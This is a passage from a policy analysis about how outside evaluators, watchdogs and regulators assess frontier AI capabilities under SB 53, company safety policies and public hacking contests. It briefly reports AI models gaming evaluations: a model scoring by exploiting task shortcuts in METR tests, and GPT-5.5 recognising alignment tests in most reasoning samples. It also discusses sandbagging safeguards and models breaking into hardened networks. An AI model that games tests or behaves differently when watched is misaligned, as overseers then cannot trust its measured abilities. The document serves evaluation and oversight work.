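All four kinds of incident concern frontier models. Even a death caused by losing control of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not be a critical safety incident. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models.

Some of the most capable models on the market may fall into this gap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these advanced the frontier of AI ability. If Kaplan's totals count everything that SB 53 counts, the models below 10^26 are not "frontier models" in California. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained at least one model above that threshold,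 but its duties to assess and report on particular models would not cover the smaller ones.

A fixed compute threshold like California's or the EU's will miss a growing number of capable models as methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a developer that needed 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would need only 5 × 10^25 in 2027, which is below California's threshold. A compute threshold may still separate stronger from weaker models fairly well when they are trained in the same year by similar methods.

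Legislators still had sensible reasons to use a computing threshold. A developer can estimate its computing before training begins and so knows its duties in advance, while capability tests can't be run until there is a model, and their results vary with the scaffold and the tester's skill. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple that is to determine and whether others can verify the answer.

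Compute does well on the first two criteria and badly on the third. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high, so outsiders could easily have believed that SB 53 covered a model when it did not. Ability does badly on the first two criteria but well on the third, because outsiders can test a model that is on sale, while they cannot count the operations in a company's data centre.

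The federal government has tried a threshold based on ability. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to the first outside users. The article objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. That would improve the test, but hobbyists still could not show that a model meets a secret standard.

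California could keep its compute threshold and also let regulators designate smaller models based on evidence of what they can do, as the European Commission can. Companies would still know in most cases whether the law applied to them. Regulators could then use an outsider's replicated finding to bring a smaller model under the law, which they can't do now.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released the week before. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The group did not need to test the model, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said it was the company's first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s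 new AI safety law*).

The complaint compared OpenAI's published framework with its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. Once a model reached high cybersecurity risk, the framework called for special safeguards to prevent it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The report placed GPT-5.3-Codex in that category. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release, which would violate the framework if the group had read it correctly.

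OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to the safety report, the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

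The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the ability, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

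The dispute raised two questions that call for different evidence. The first is what OpenAI's framework meant when the company released the model, which a lawyer can investigate by reading the framework and its earlier versions. An explanation OpenAI published with the model is weak evidence, because by then the company had an interest in the answer. The second is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, which outsiders could have helped answer by testing it. Complete logs of the model finishing long projects without help would have been evidence against OpenAI's defence, even under the company's own reading of its policy. A benchmark result for an earlier model is less direct evidence, because the benchmark may have measured a different kind of autonomy.

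Showing that OpenAI could not rule the ability out would also not be enough in court. The Attorney General would normally have to prove a violation, and a company does not break its promise by admitting the limits of its tests. The Midas Project's point is stronger as a criticism of the policy, because if a safeguard depends on an ability that nobody can measure well, the company can decide for itself whether the safeguard applies.

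The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project could do nothing further under SB 53, which gives private groups no right to sue. The law also does not require the Attorney General to answer a complaint, so the public may never learn whether the state rejected this one or left it alone.

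Watchdogs have used the same method in other cases. Before SB 53 took effect, AI Lab Watch pointed out that xAI had violated its new safety policy by releasing a coding model (Drew, *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*). In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second allegation against OpenAI, claiming that the company had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A missing document is easier to prove than a missing safeguard because anyone can check whether the company has published the document.

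ARI predicted that SB 53 would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions, since the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Groups that read company documents closely fill part of that gap at little cost, but they can act only on what companies disclose. If OpenAI had wrongly rated GPT-5.3-Codex below "high", the Midas Project would have had no contradiction to find, and only someone who tested the model could have exposed the mistake.

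As in Brussels, California's visible enforcement followed a real intrusion. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the California Attorney General's Office announced a demand for evidence from OpenAI in late September, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

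### Whether evaluators should need a licence

Lawmakers now want more outside checks on AI developers, and many of their proposals rely on independent verification organisations, which are expert bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared the laws and bills. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but does not require developers to hire one. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Its law calls for competent and financially independent auditors but does not name a body to license them. New York has also adopted a law modelled partly on SB 53, according to Singer and colleagues.

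Three federal proposals differ on whether AI evaluators need a licence. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, license the organisations that audit frontier models twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would also require assessments every six months, by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. The Next Web reported in October that a draft Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence.

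Licensing auditors has advantages when audits are mandatory. Auditors see confidential material and may handle model weights, so the government has reason to check their security and financial ties. Without licensing, a developer might also choose a friendly or incompetent auditor. But Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' staff and contractors, who often think alike about AI risks. Licensing could entrench that group if only its members could afford to qualify.

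The harm to outsiders would depend on what the licence was for. If only licensed bodies could perform the required audits, a hobbyist could still test a model and report the result. But if regulators could consider only licensed bodies' findings, they would have to ignore the hobbyist's evidence however good it was. California's SB 813 suggests a better approach. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that an audit under that law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues a company over harm from AI. Regulators could similarly give a finding more weight if it came from a licensed body, without requiring a licence to consider it.

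### What the government would have to prove

Under Anthropic's draft, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government could block a model only if an evaluation found that it posed "imminent catastrophic risk" through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. The Next Web reported that the government would have to show this to a court. The two other federal proposals centre on regular audits to check that developers are managing catastrophic risks. Such audits can reveal a weakness long before a disaster is close.

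A capability finding alone could rarely satisfy an imminence test. Suppose replication has made the hobbyist's claim 95% likely to be true, and that experts see a 2% chance, if it is true, that somebody will use the capability for a billion-dollar attack within a month. The chance of such an attack that month is then about 1.9%. A judge could reasonably conclude that no catastrophe was imminent, even though the capability almost certainly existed.

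Yet a 1.9% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $19 million. A one-month suspension that prevented the attack would be worth imposing if it cost users and the company less than that. Anthropic's test would probably forbid it unless the court read "imminent" to describe the risk and not the attack. The case for such a strict test is that officials can misjudge these probabilities or use the power for political ends, and wrongly blocking a model may cost far more than $19 million. Court review and a short time limit would reduce those dangers without making the government wait until an attack was close.

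California may choose a different standard. A November 2026 report for Governor Gavin Newsom recommended mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order the immediate shutdown of dangerous models in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. The effect on hobbyists would depend largely on how the legislature widened incident reporting. If it only removed the requirement of death or injury, the state would receive reports of another incident like the Hugging Face one, but not of a dangerous ability that somebody had found before anyone used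 it. To receive those findings too, California would have to let the public report hazards.

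## Company safety policies and the evaluators companies choose

The hobbyist could also send the report to the company that built the model. The company could repeat the test faster than any regulator, because it has the model, the computing power and the ability to switch off the safeguards. It may have promised to take extra precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. But Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves whether their own models have reached that level, and neither has expressly promised to reassess a model because an outsider reports a new ability.

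### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Its four capability thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and AI that automates research. There is no threshold for hacking, so if the hobbyist's model came from Anthropic, a break-in on a well-defended network would not by itself cross any threshold, however good the logs were. Anthropic deals with legal duties, including those under SB 53, in separate documents.

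An outsider would also struggle to prove that a model had crossed the research threshold. Anthropic will consider it met "if we determine" either that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has dramatically accelerated AI progress, roughly doubling its pace. Much of the evidence for either finding is inside the company. The weapons thresholds depend more on what a model can do for its users, which outsiders can study, but the policy does not specify a test or a passing score. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

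Outside evidence can appear in the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, which cover all of its publicly deployed models. Each report includes evaluations by the company and by external parties "as appropriate", and other evidence the company considered, also "as appropriate". An outsider's logs could count as other evidence, but Anthropic decides how much weight they deserve and whether to mention them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. They normally wait until afterwards to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees set up to protect the company's public mission.

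Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis between Risk Reports, but only when it determines that a new model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. New evidence about a model already on sale does not require such an analysis. If a finding arrived the day after a Risk Report, Anthropic could wait six months to respond publicly, and could then leave the finding out of the next report.

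The policy provides for outside review of the Risk Reports. Anthropic must arrange a review if it concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The Trust can also ask for a review, a power it gained in April 2026 according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need expertise in evaluating dangerous capabilities, may not have a financial interest in the company, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. They see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

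These rules would make it hard for Anthropic to hire a friendly reviewer. However, the reviewers judge the company's reasoning, and the policy does not require them to test the model. If Anthropic's tests missed an ability, a reviewer might notice that the tests were weak but would not necessarily discover what the model could do.

If an employee reports a possible breach of its safety policy, Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The policy has no similar process for the public. The employee process covers breaches of the policy, so it may not help when a model has an undiscovered ability but no one has broken a rule.

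Anthropic's record shows why it needs outside evidence. In October 2024, it disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic's conflict of interest in judging its own product matters more as that judgement becomes more subjective.

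Anthropic writes in its policy that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

The hobbyist's finding fits OpenAI's policy much better. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It can reach Critical by inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. If a model broke into a well-defended network without human help, that would be evidence that it had reached High, and possibly Critical.

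Inside OpenAI, staff compile the test results for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. It then recommends a decision to the chief executive or the chief executive's delegate, who makes the final decision and may act without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

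The advisory group bases its judgement on the "totality of available evidence". This wording is broad enough to include a hobbyist's logs, but OpenAI does not promise to seek or respond to such evidence. If OpenAI decides that a model needs deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators on the model's capabilities, but only "when available and feasible".

Timing is another obstacle, because OpenAI applies the framework mainly when it is about to release a new model or significantly change an existing one, while most outsiders can test a model only after its release. OpenAI acknowledges that one round of testing sets a lower bound on a model's ability, and it promises to follow improvements in elicitation and reassess its evaluations "as needed". But it does not commit to retesting a model that an outsider has shown to be more capable than expected.

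OpenAI has made a firmer promise about safeguards. It will check the information and review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected. If OpenAI had designed the public version of a model to refuse this kind of attack, a successful break-in would show both that the model had the ability and that the safeguards had failed. The hobbyist could then give OpenAI a stated reason to investigate by reporting a safeguard failure, but not by presenting the same logs only as proof of the ability. OpenAI could remove this difference by extending its promise to cover reasonable evidence that a model is more capable than OpenAI had judged.

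OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, comes closest to a duty to reassess. It covers models subject to the EU's AI Act. If OpenAI has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting a model's risks, it will carry out a new risk assessment and update its report on the model as appropriate. The framework's examples of what could undermine that basis are further training, riskier uses of the model and serious incidents. Outside findings are not listed, but the wording does not exclude them.

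Whether the hobbyist's report would meet this test depends on why OpenAI had accepted the risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether a report gives reasonable grounds for doubt. If OpenAI had reasoned that the model could not break into a defended network, a replicated break-in would refute that argument, and even an unreplicated one with complete logs might give reasonable grounds to doubt it. If OpenAI already knew about the ability and was relying on safeguards, a break-in would matter a great deal if it got past them but would add little if they were switched off.

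The same framework describes how OpenAI triages possible safety incidents, which it may learn about from users, the press or regulators. A test result may not count as an incident, but a letter from a regulator would at least come through a channel that OpenAI has promised to monitor. This gives regulators an easy way to help a hobbyist whose message the company has ignored.

OpenAI designates the governance framework as the one it publishes under SB 53. This could complicate complaints like the Midas Project's, which relied on the Preparedness Framework.

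### How OpenAI decided that Astra was dangerous

OpenAI applied its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, to its model Astra on the basis of expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. On 7 August 2026, before the model's release, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI tightened security around the model, began monitoring its use for risky actions, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

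OpenAI therefore imposed temporary restrictions before it had proof. "Cannot rule out" is a low standard, because it requires precautions unless someone can show that the ability is absent. The hobbyist's report, with its roughly 30% chance of being true, would easily meet that standard if OpenAI applied it to outsiders' evidence. OpenAI has a reason to treat its own results differently, since its staff can check them within hours and know exactly how they ran the tests. That difference justifies checking the hobbyist's result quickly, but it doesn't justify ignoring it.

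After gathering more evidence, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model had reached the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

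The expert tests are the most persuasive part of this evidence, because the model could not have memorised how to exploit flaws that nobody had found. They also match the framework's definition of Critical, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, though how many count as "many" is a matter of judgement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, reports more mixed results. On its test of attacks on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those in the highest category. These results could be a reason for alarm or evidence that the model still had clear limits.

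OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing the rating. Three months later, on 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as having no intentionally planted way in. The National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design.

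Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported the main figures.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time to break in | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newest model's 12 successes in 12 runs are unlikely to be luck, since a model that normally succeeded three times in four would manage that only about 3% of the time. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is a little weaker because its figure leaves out unfinished runs, some of which might have failed. AISI cautions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. A setup error had also given the models extra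 access at the start, and no human defenders were trying to stop them.

AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results could not have caused GPT-6 Astra's rating, which OpenAI had announced three months earlier, but they are valuable because a government body reached the same conclusion using a test OpenAI had not designed. This agreement is little evidence of what OpenAI would have done if AISI had disagreed. A company faces a harder decision when an outside result contradicts a reassuring rating shortly before a profitable release.

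### What chosen evaluators can do, and what they depend on

Hobbyists could not have supplied this evidence in August because the public did not yet have the model. After the release, most outsiders still had to test it with its safeguards on. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An outsider who failed to get Astra to break into a network might therefore have measured only how reliably it refuses.

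Chosen evaluators can avoid this problem. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the company also gives evaluators advice on getting the most out of its models. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo, another evaluation organisation, see records of the models' reasoning, which can reveal whether a model suspects that it is being tested. When Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Someone who saw only the answers would have missed this reason for caution.

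Money is a smaller obstacle for hobbyists than access to realistic tests. Many could pay for a few attempts at a test like Zero Energy, where a typical success costs $168, but few could spend five months building a realistic network or have a national security agency review it. They could avoid much of that work if AISI or another trusted body let outsiders use its old test networks under supervision. But the networks would become less useful for testing new models if details of them leaked into training data.

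Institutions are also better equipped to test dangerous abilities safely, but they can fail. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that tests by two of its outside evaluators had gone beyond their intended boundaries, and announced a review of its approach to third-party testing. These cases weaken the claim that selecting evaluators guarantees safe testing, but they do not show that hobbyists would do better. Someone working alone would usually have less monitoring and nobody to call when a test went wrong. A hobbyist who wants to show that a model can attack a network should attack only an isolated one, and regulators should not reward evidence obtained by endangering others.

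Evaluators with deeper access depend on the company that grants it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether a model needs outside testing. A company can also decide how long testers have, which version they receive and whether to invite them again. This can affect the work of even honest evaluators, who may avoid tests that would annoy the company or run out of time before trying an unusual approach.

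Such dependence should reduce trust in reassuring results far more than in alarming ones. With the figures assumed earlier, an independent tester who finds nothing lowers the chance that the hobbyist's claim is true from 30% to about 4%. If an equally skilled evaluator hides about half of its alarming results to protect its relationship with the company, its report of finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 19%. If it reports the ability, the chance rises to about 95%, the same as with the independent tester, because an evaluator afraid of offending the company has no reason to invent a danger. The main exception is when the company wants a frightening result to advertise how powerful its model is.

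Regulators should record the quality of evidence separately from the independence of its source, because a single "credibility" score would hide how sources differ in what they can show. An evaluator with full access and a financial tie to the developer may produce excellent evidence that a model has an ability but weak evidence that it lacks one. A hobbyist with complete logs and no ties may also prove that a model has an ability, but usually lacks the access to rule one out.

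### What a report should state

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook sets out what evaluators should disclose. It asks them to state first whether they are testing if a model has an ability, if its safeguards withstand attack, or how it compares with other models. The right test differs in each case. To find out what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest realistic scaffold (OpenAI's term is "harness"). To compare two models fairly, the evaluator should normally give them the same tools and budget, even if the test then misses some of what they can do.

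Under the playbook, evaluators should also look for errors that could distort the result. METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows how large such errors can be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those successes the estimate fell to about six hours. The evaluators could make this correction because they had records of what the model did, which a hobbyist who kept only the final scores would lack.

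Tests also commonly understate ability. Since a small token budget can hide ability, OpenAI recommends describing a result as a lower bound if performance is still rising at the largest budget tested. Other tests produce false failures because files are missing, the scoring is unfair or the model refuses to take part.

The playbook does not list human help as a separate item, but any report about ability should include it. The checklist below adds human help and complete logs to the playbook's items.

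| Fact | What the tester should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test concerns an ability, a safeguard or a comparison | A good test of one may be a poor test of another |
| Model | Exact version, settings, date and means of access | Companies change models without changing their names |
| Scaffold | Software, tools, instructions and prompts | Others need the same setup to repeat the test |
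| Safeguards | On, off or bypassed, and how | A refusal can hide an ability |
| Budget | Tokens, time and money for each attempt | A larger budget may turn failure into success |
| Attempts | Every attempt, including failures and unfinished runs | Readers can work out how often the model succeeds |
| Human help | Every hint, correction or choice a person made | The person may have supplied the missing skill |
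| Task and scoring | What the model had to do and how the tester judged success | A faulty task can produce false successes or failures |
| Validity checks | Any search for shortcuts, known answers or deliberate underperformance | Scores alone cannot reveal these problems |
| Logs | The complete record of what the model did | Others can check most of the facts above |

Budget and number of attempts are most useful together. Suppose the hobbyist's model broke in once in 200 attempts, at $5 per attempt. The average cost of a break-in would be $1,000, which many criminals could afford, even though the success rate is only 0.5%. At $5,000 per attempt, the average would be $1 million, which far fewer attackers could afford. The playbook recommends reporting this expected cost for the same reason.

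OpenAI asks those who evaluate its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its own programming tool. This is a sensible minimum, because many users have the same tool. But OpenAI has an interest in how people test its products, so regulators should scrutinize its advice before adopting it. A company could misuse the demand for strong scaffolds to dismiss a hobbyist's work as amateurish. A poor scaffold is a bad reason to dismiss a success, because a model that succeeds despite it can probably do more with a better one.

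A long checklist could also exclude the people it should help. A hobbyist may not know the exact version of a model if the company does not disclose it, and may be unable to test whether the model is deliberately underperforming. A regulator should ask for missing facts before rejecting a report, and should require only those needed to repeat the test, mainly the model, scaffold, task and logs. The hobbyist should send dangerous details privately, since complete logs of a successful attack could teach others to carry it out.

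Companies should have to meet the same standard when they reply. If a company says only that it could not reproduce the hobbyist's break-in, a regulator cannot tell whether the company tried 500 times with the hobbyist's scaffold or three times with a simpler one. The regulator could tell from a reply that included the facts in the checklist, nearly all of which the company already has.

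## A hacking contest that raised estimates of AI ability

A company that chooses its evaluators also decides how many people will look for an ability. In March 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, instead let anyone with an AI hacking agent (a model and its scaffold) compete against human teams in two public contests. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the agents did far better than the organisers had expected. The results are good evidence that AI agents could solve certain hacking puzzles, but much weaker evidence of how the agents compared with people or what they could do to a real target.

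### The two contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, every team gets the same puzzles, each hiding a short string of text called a flag. One puzzle might be a badly encrypted message, another a program whose workings the team must reconstruct without the source code. Teams submit the flags they find to the contest website, which checks them automatically and awards points. Ties go to the faster team. Because nobody has to judge the quality of an answer, false successes should be rarer than in many AI tests, though the check doesn't show whether a person or a machine found the flag.

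The first contest, "AI vs. Humans", ran for 48 hours on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for practising hacking. It offered 20 puzzles and $7,500 in prizes, and 403 teams registered. Palisade wanted AI to solve about half the puzzles, so it set the difficulty by testing one of its own agents, React&Plan, on older puzzles in the same style. In the contest, React&Plan solved 14 of the 20, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19.

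"Cyber Apocalypse", a much larger annual event on the same platform, began five days after the first contest ended. It had 62 puzzles and 8,129 registered teams. Two AI teams entered four agents, three of which were Palisade's.

| Agent | Who ran it | "AI vs. Humans": solved of 20 (rank) | "Cyber Apocalypse": solved of 62 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A security start-up | 19 (20th) | 20 (859th) |
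| Palisade Claude Code | The organisers | 19 (21st) | 5 (2,496th) |
| FCT | A leading AI company | 19 (30th) | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | An individual | 19 (33rd) | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 (34th) | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual | 14 (65th) | Did not enter |
| Palisade React&Plan | The organisers | 14 (66th) | 2 (3,199th) |
| Palisade Aider | The organisers | Did not enter | 3 (2,953rd) |

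The entrants included an AI developer, Anthropic, which reported that its model Claude got the same score and rank as FCT in "AI vs. Humans". An employee started the agent 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have ranked 22nd instead of 30th if it had started on time, so small differences in rank are weak evidence of differences in ability.

The person behind Imperturbable spent 17 hours on the agent, while the team behind CAI spent about 500 hours on theirs. Both agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. We can't tell from these scores whether the extra hours made CAI a better agent, because no agent solved the last puzzle and the other 19 were too easy to separate the best agents. Imperturbable also relied on existing tools, a hacking scaffold called EnIGMA and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which had taken other people much longer to build. Much of the work on Imperturbable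 itself went into prompts, for example to stop the model from guessing flags. Still, one person matched the top AI score with about two days' work, which a hobbyist could easily find time for.

In "Cyber Apocalypse", CAI solved 32% of the puzzles and Palisade's best agent solved 8%. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two thirds of the puzzles required an agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade's scaffolds could not do well. React&Plan, which had solved 70% of the puzzles in a contest a week earlier, solved 3%. The agents may also have used different models or received different amounts of human attention, so scaffolds may not explain the whole gap. But anyone who had seen only Palisade's three entries would have badly underestimated what AI could do in that contest.

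CAI's final rank is also hard to interpret because its developers switched it off after three hours in both contests, according to *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025). When they switched it off in "Cyber Apocalypse", it was 22nd, with 30 of the 77 flags (some puzzles had more than one), and hundreds of teams overtook it over the following days. If it had kept running, it might have solved many more puzzles, or almost none. In a contest that Airbnb held that June, Anthropic's agent solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

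### Paying the public to find hidden abilities

Palisade had good reason to look for help with elicitation. In Meta's test of hacking skills, CyberSecEval 2, models succeeded at 5% of one kind of memory attack and 24% of another. Google's Project Naptime raised those figures to 100% and 76% with what Petrov and Volkov call straightforward changes to the agent. On another test, InterCode-CTF, researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% with GPT-4o. Palisade's own team reached 92% after five weeks of work. The second example is especially convincing because Palisade used the same model, so the earlier researchers had missed more than half of what it could do.

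Petrov and Volkov propose "elicitation bounties", prizes for whoever gets the best performance from an AI system on a given task. Hackers already hold hundreds of capture-the-flag contests a year, so a government agency could pay for the prizes and coordination needed to add an AI track to one, instead of building its own tests. AI companies could use the results to check their internal evaluations.

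One reason to involve many teams is that they are less likely than a single team to miss an ability. If each team has a 20% chance of finding the scaffold that reveals it, one team will miss it 80% of the time. Seven teams working independently will all miss it about 21% of the time, and 20 teams about 1%. Teams that start from the same popular tool are not fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

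The two contests give mixed evidence that the crowd was necessary. In the first, Palisade's version of Claude Code, an off-the-shelf tool with a prompt about hacking contests, finished one place behind the winning AI agent. Palisade could have avoided much of its surprise by testing a second agent when it set the difficulty. The second contest is better evidence for the proposal, because an outside team solved four times as many puzzles as the organisers' best agent. But in-house teams can also improve their own results. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of focused work on the scaffold raised one model's score on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

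A bounty also costs more than its prize. CAI's team won $750 in "AI vs. Humans", about $1.50 for each hour it had spent on the agent, so something other than the prize must have paid for most of the work. Palisade expected security start-ups to enter for the publicity and invited nine. None accepted, although CAI's makers entered without a targeted invitation. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the start-ups had private customers to satisfy or could prove themselves in other ways. If the best agents don't enter, the winning score in an open contest is only a lower bound on what AI can do. Prizes for better hacking agents could also give criminals better tools, particularly when the developers publish their code, as CAI's did. That risk was probably tolerable for the puzzles of 2025, but a bounty for breaking into hardened systems would need private submissions.

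### Top 5% of whom?

In their abstract, Petrov and Volkov say that the AI teams ranked in the top 5% and the top 10%. Both figures count every registered team, including those that solved nothing. Later in the paper, the researchers also give the results among teams that solved at least one puzzle.

| Contest | Best AI rank | Teams registered | Rank as a share | Teams that solved a puzzle | Rank as a share |
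|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI vs. Humans" | 20th | 403 | 5.0% | 158 | 12.7% |
| "Cyber Apocalypse" | 859th | 8,129 | 10.6% | 3,994 | 21.5% |

Comparing the AI with all registered teams overstates its performance. About 61% of the teams registered for "AI vs. Humans" solved nothing, and many of them may never have opened a puzzle. Counting only the teams that solved something slightly understates the AI's performance, because it leaves out teams that tried hard and failed. A fairer denominator would be the number of teams that opened at least one puzzle. Hack The Box could probably supply that number, since it records when participants first open a puzzle.

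The published counts also differ. Anthropic says 161 teams competed. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 puzzles, while Petrov and Volkov list seven agents, four of which solved 19. These differences do not change the overall result, but they show why a regulator should ask for the original scoreboard. Hack The Box also reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 puzzles. CAI came 20th, behind only those teams, with one fewer puzzle solved.

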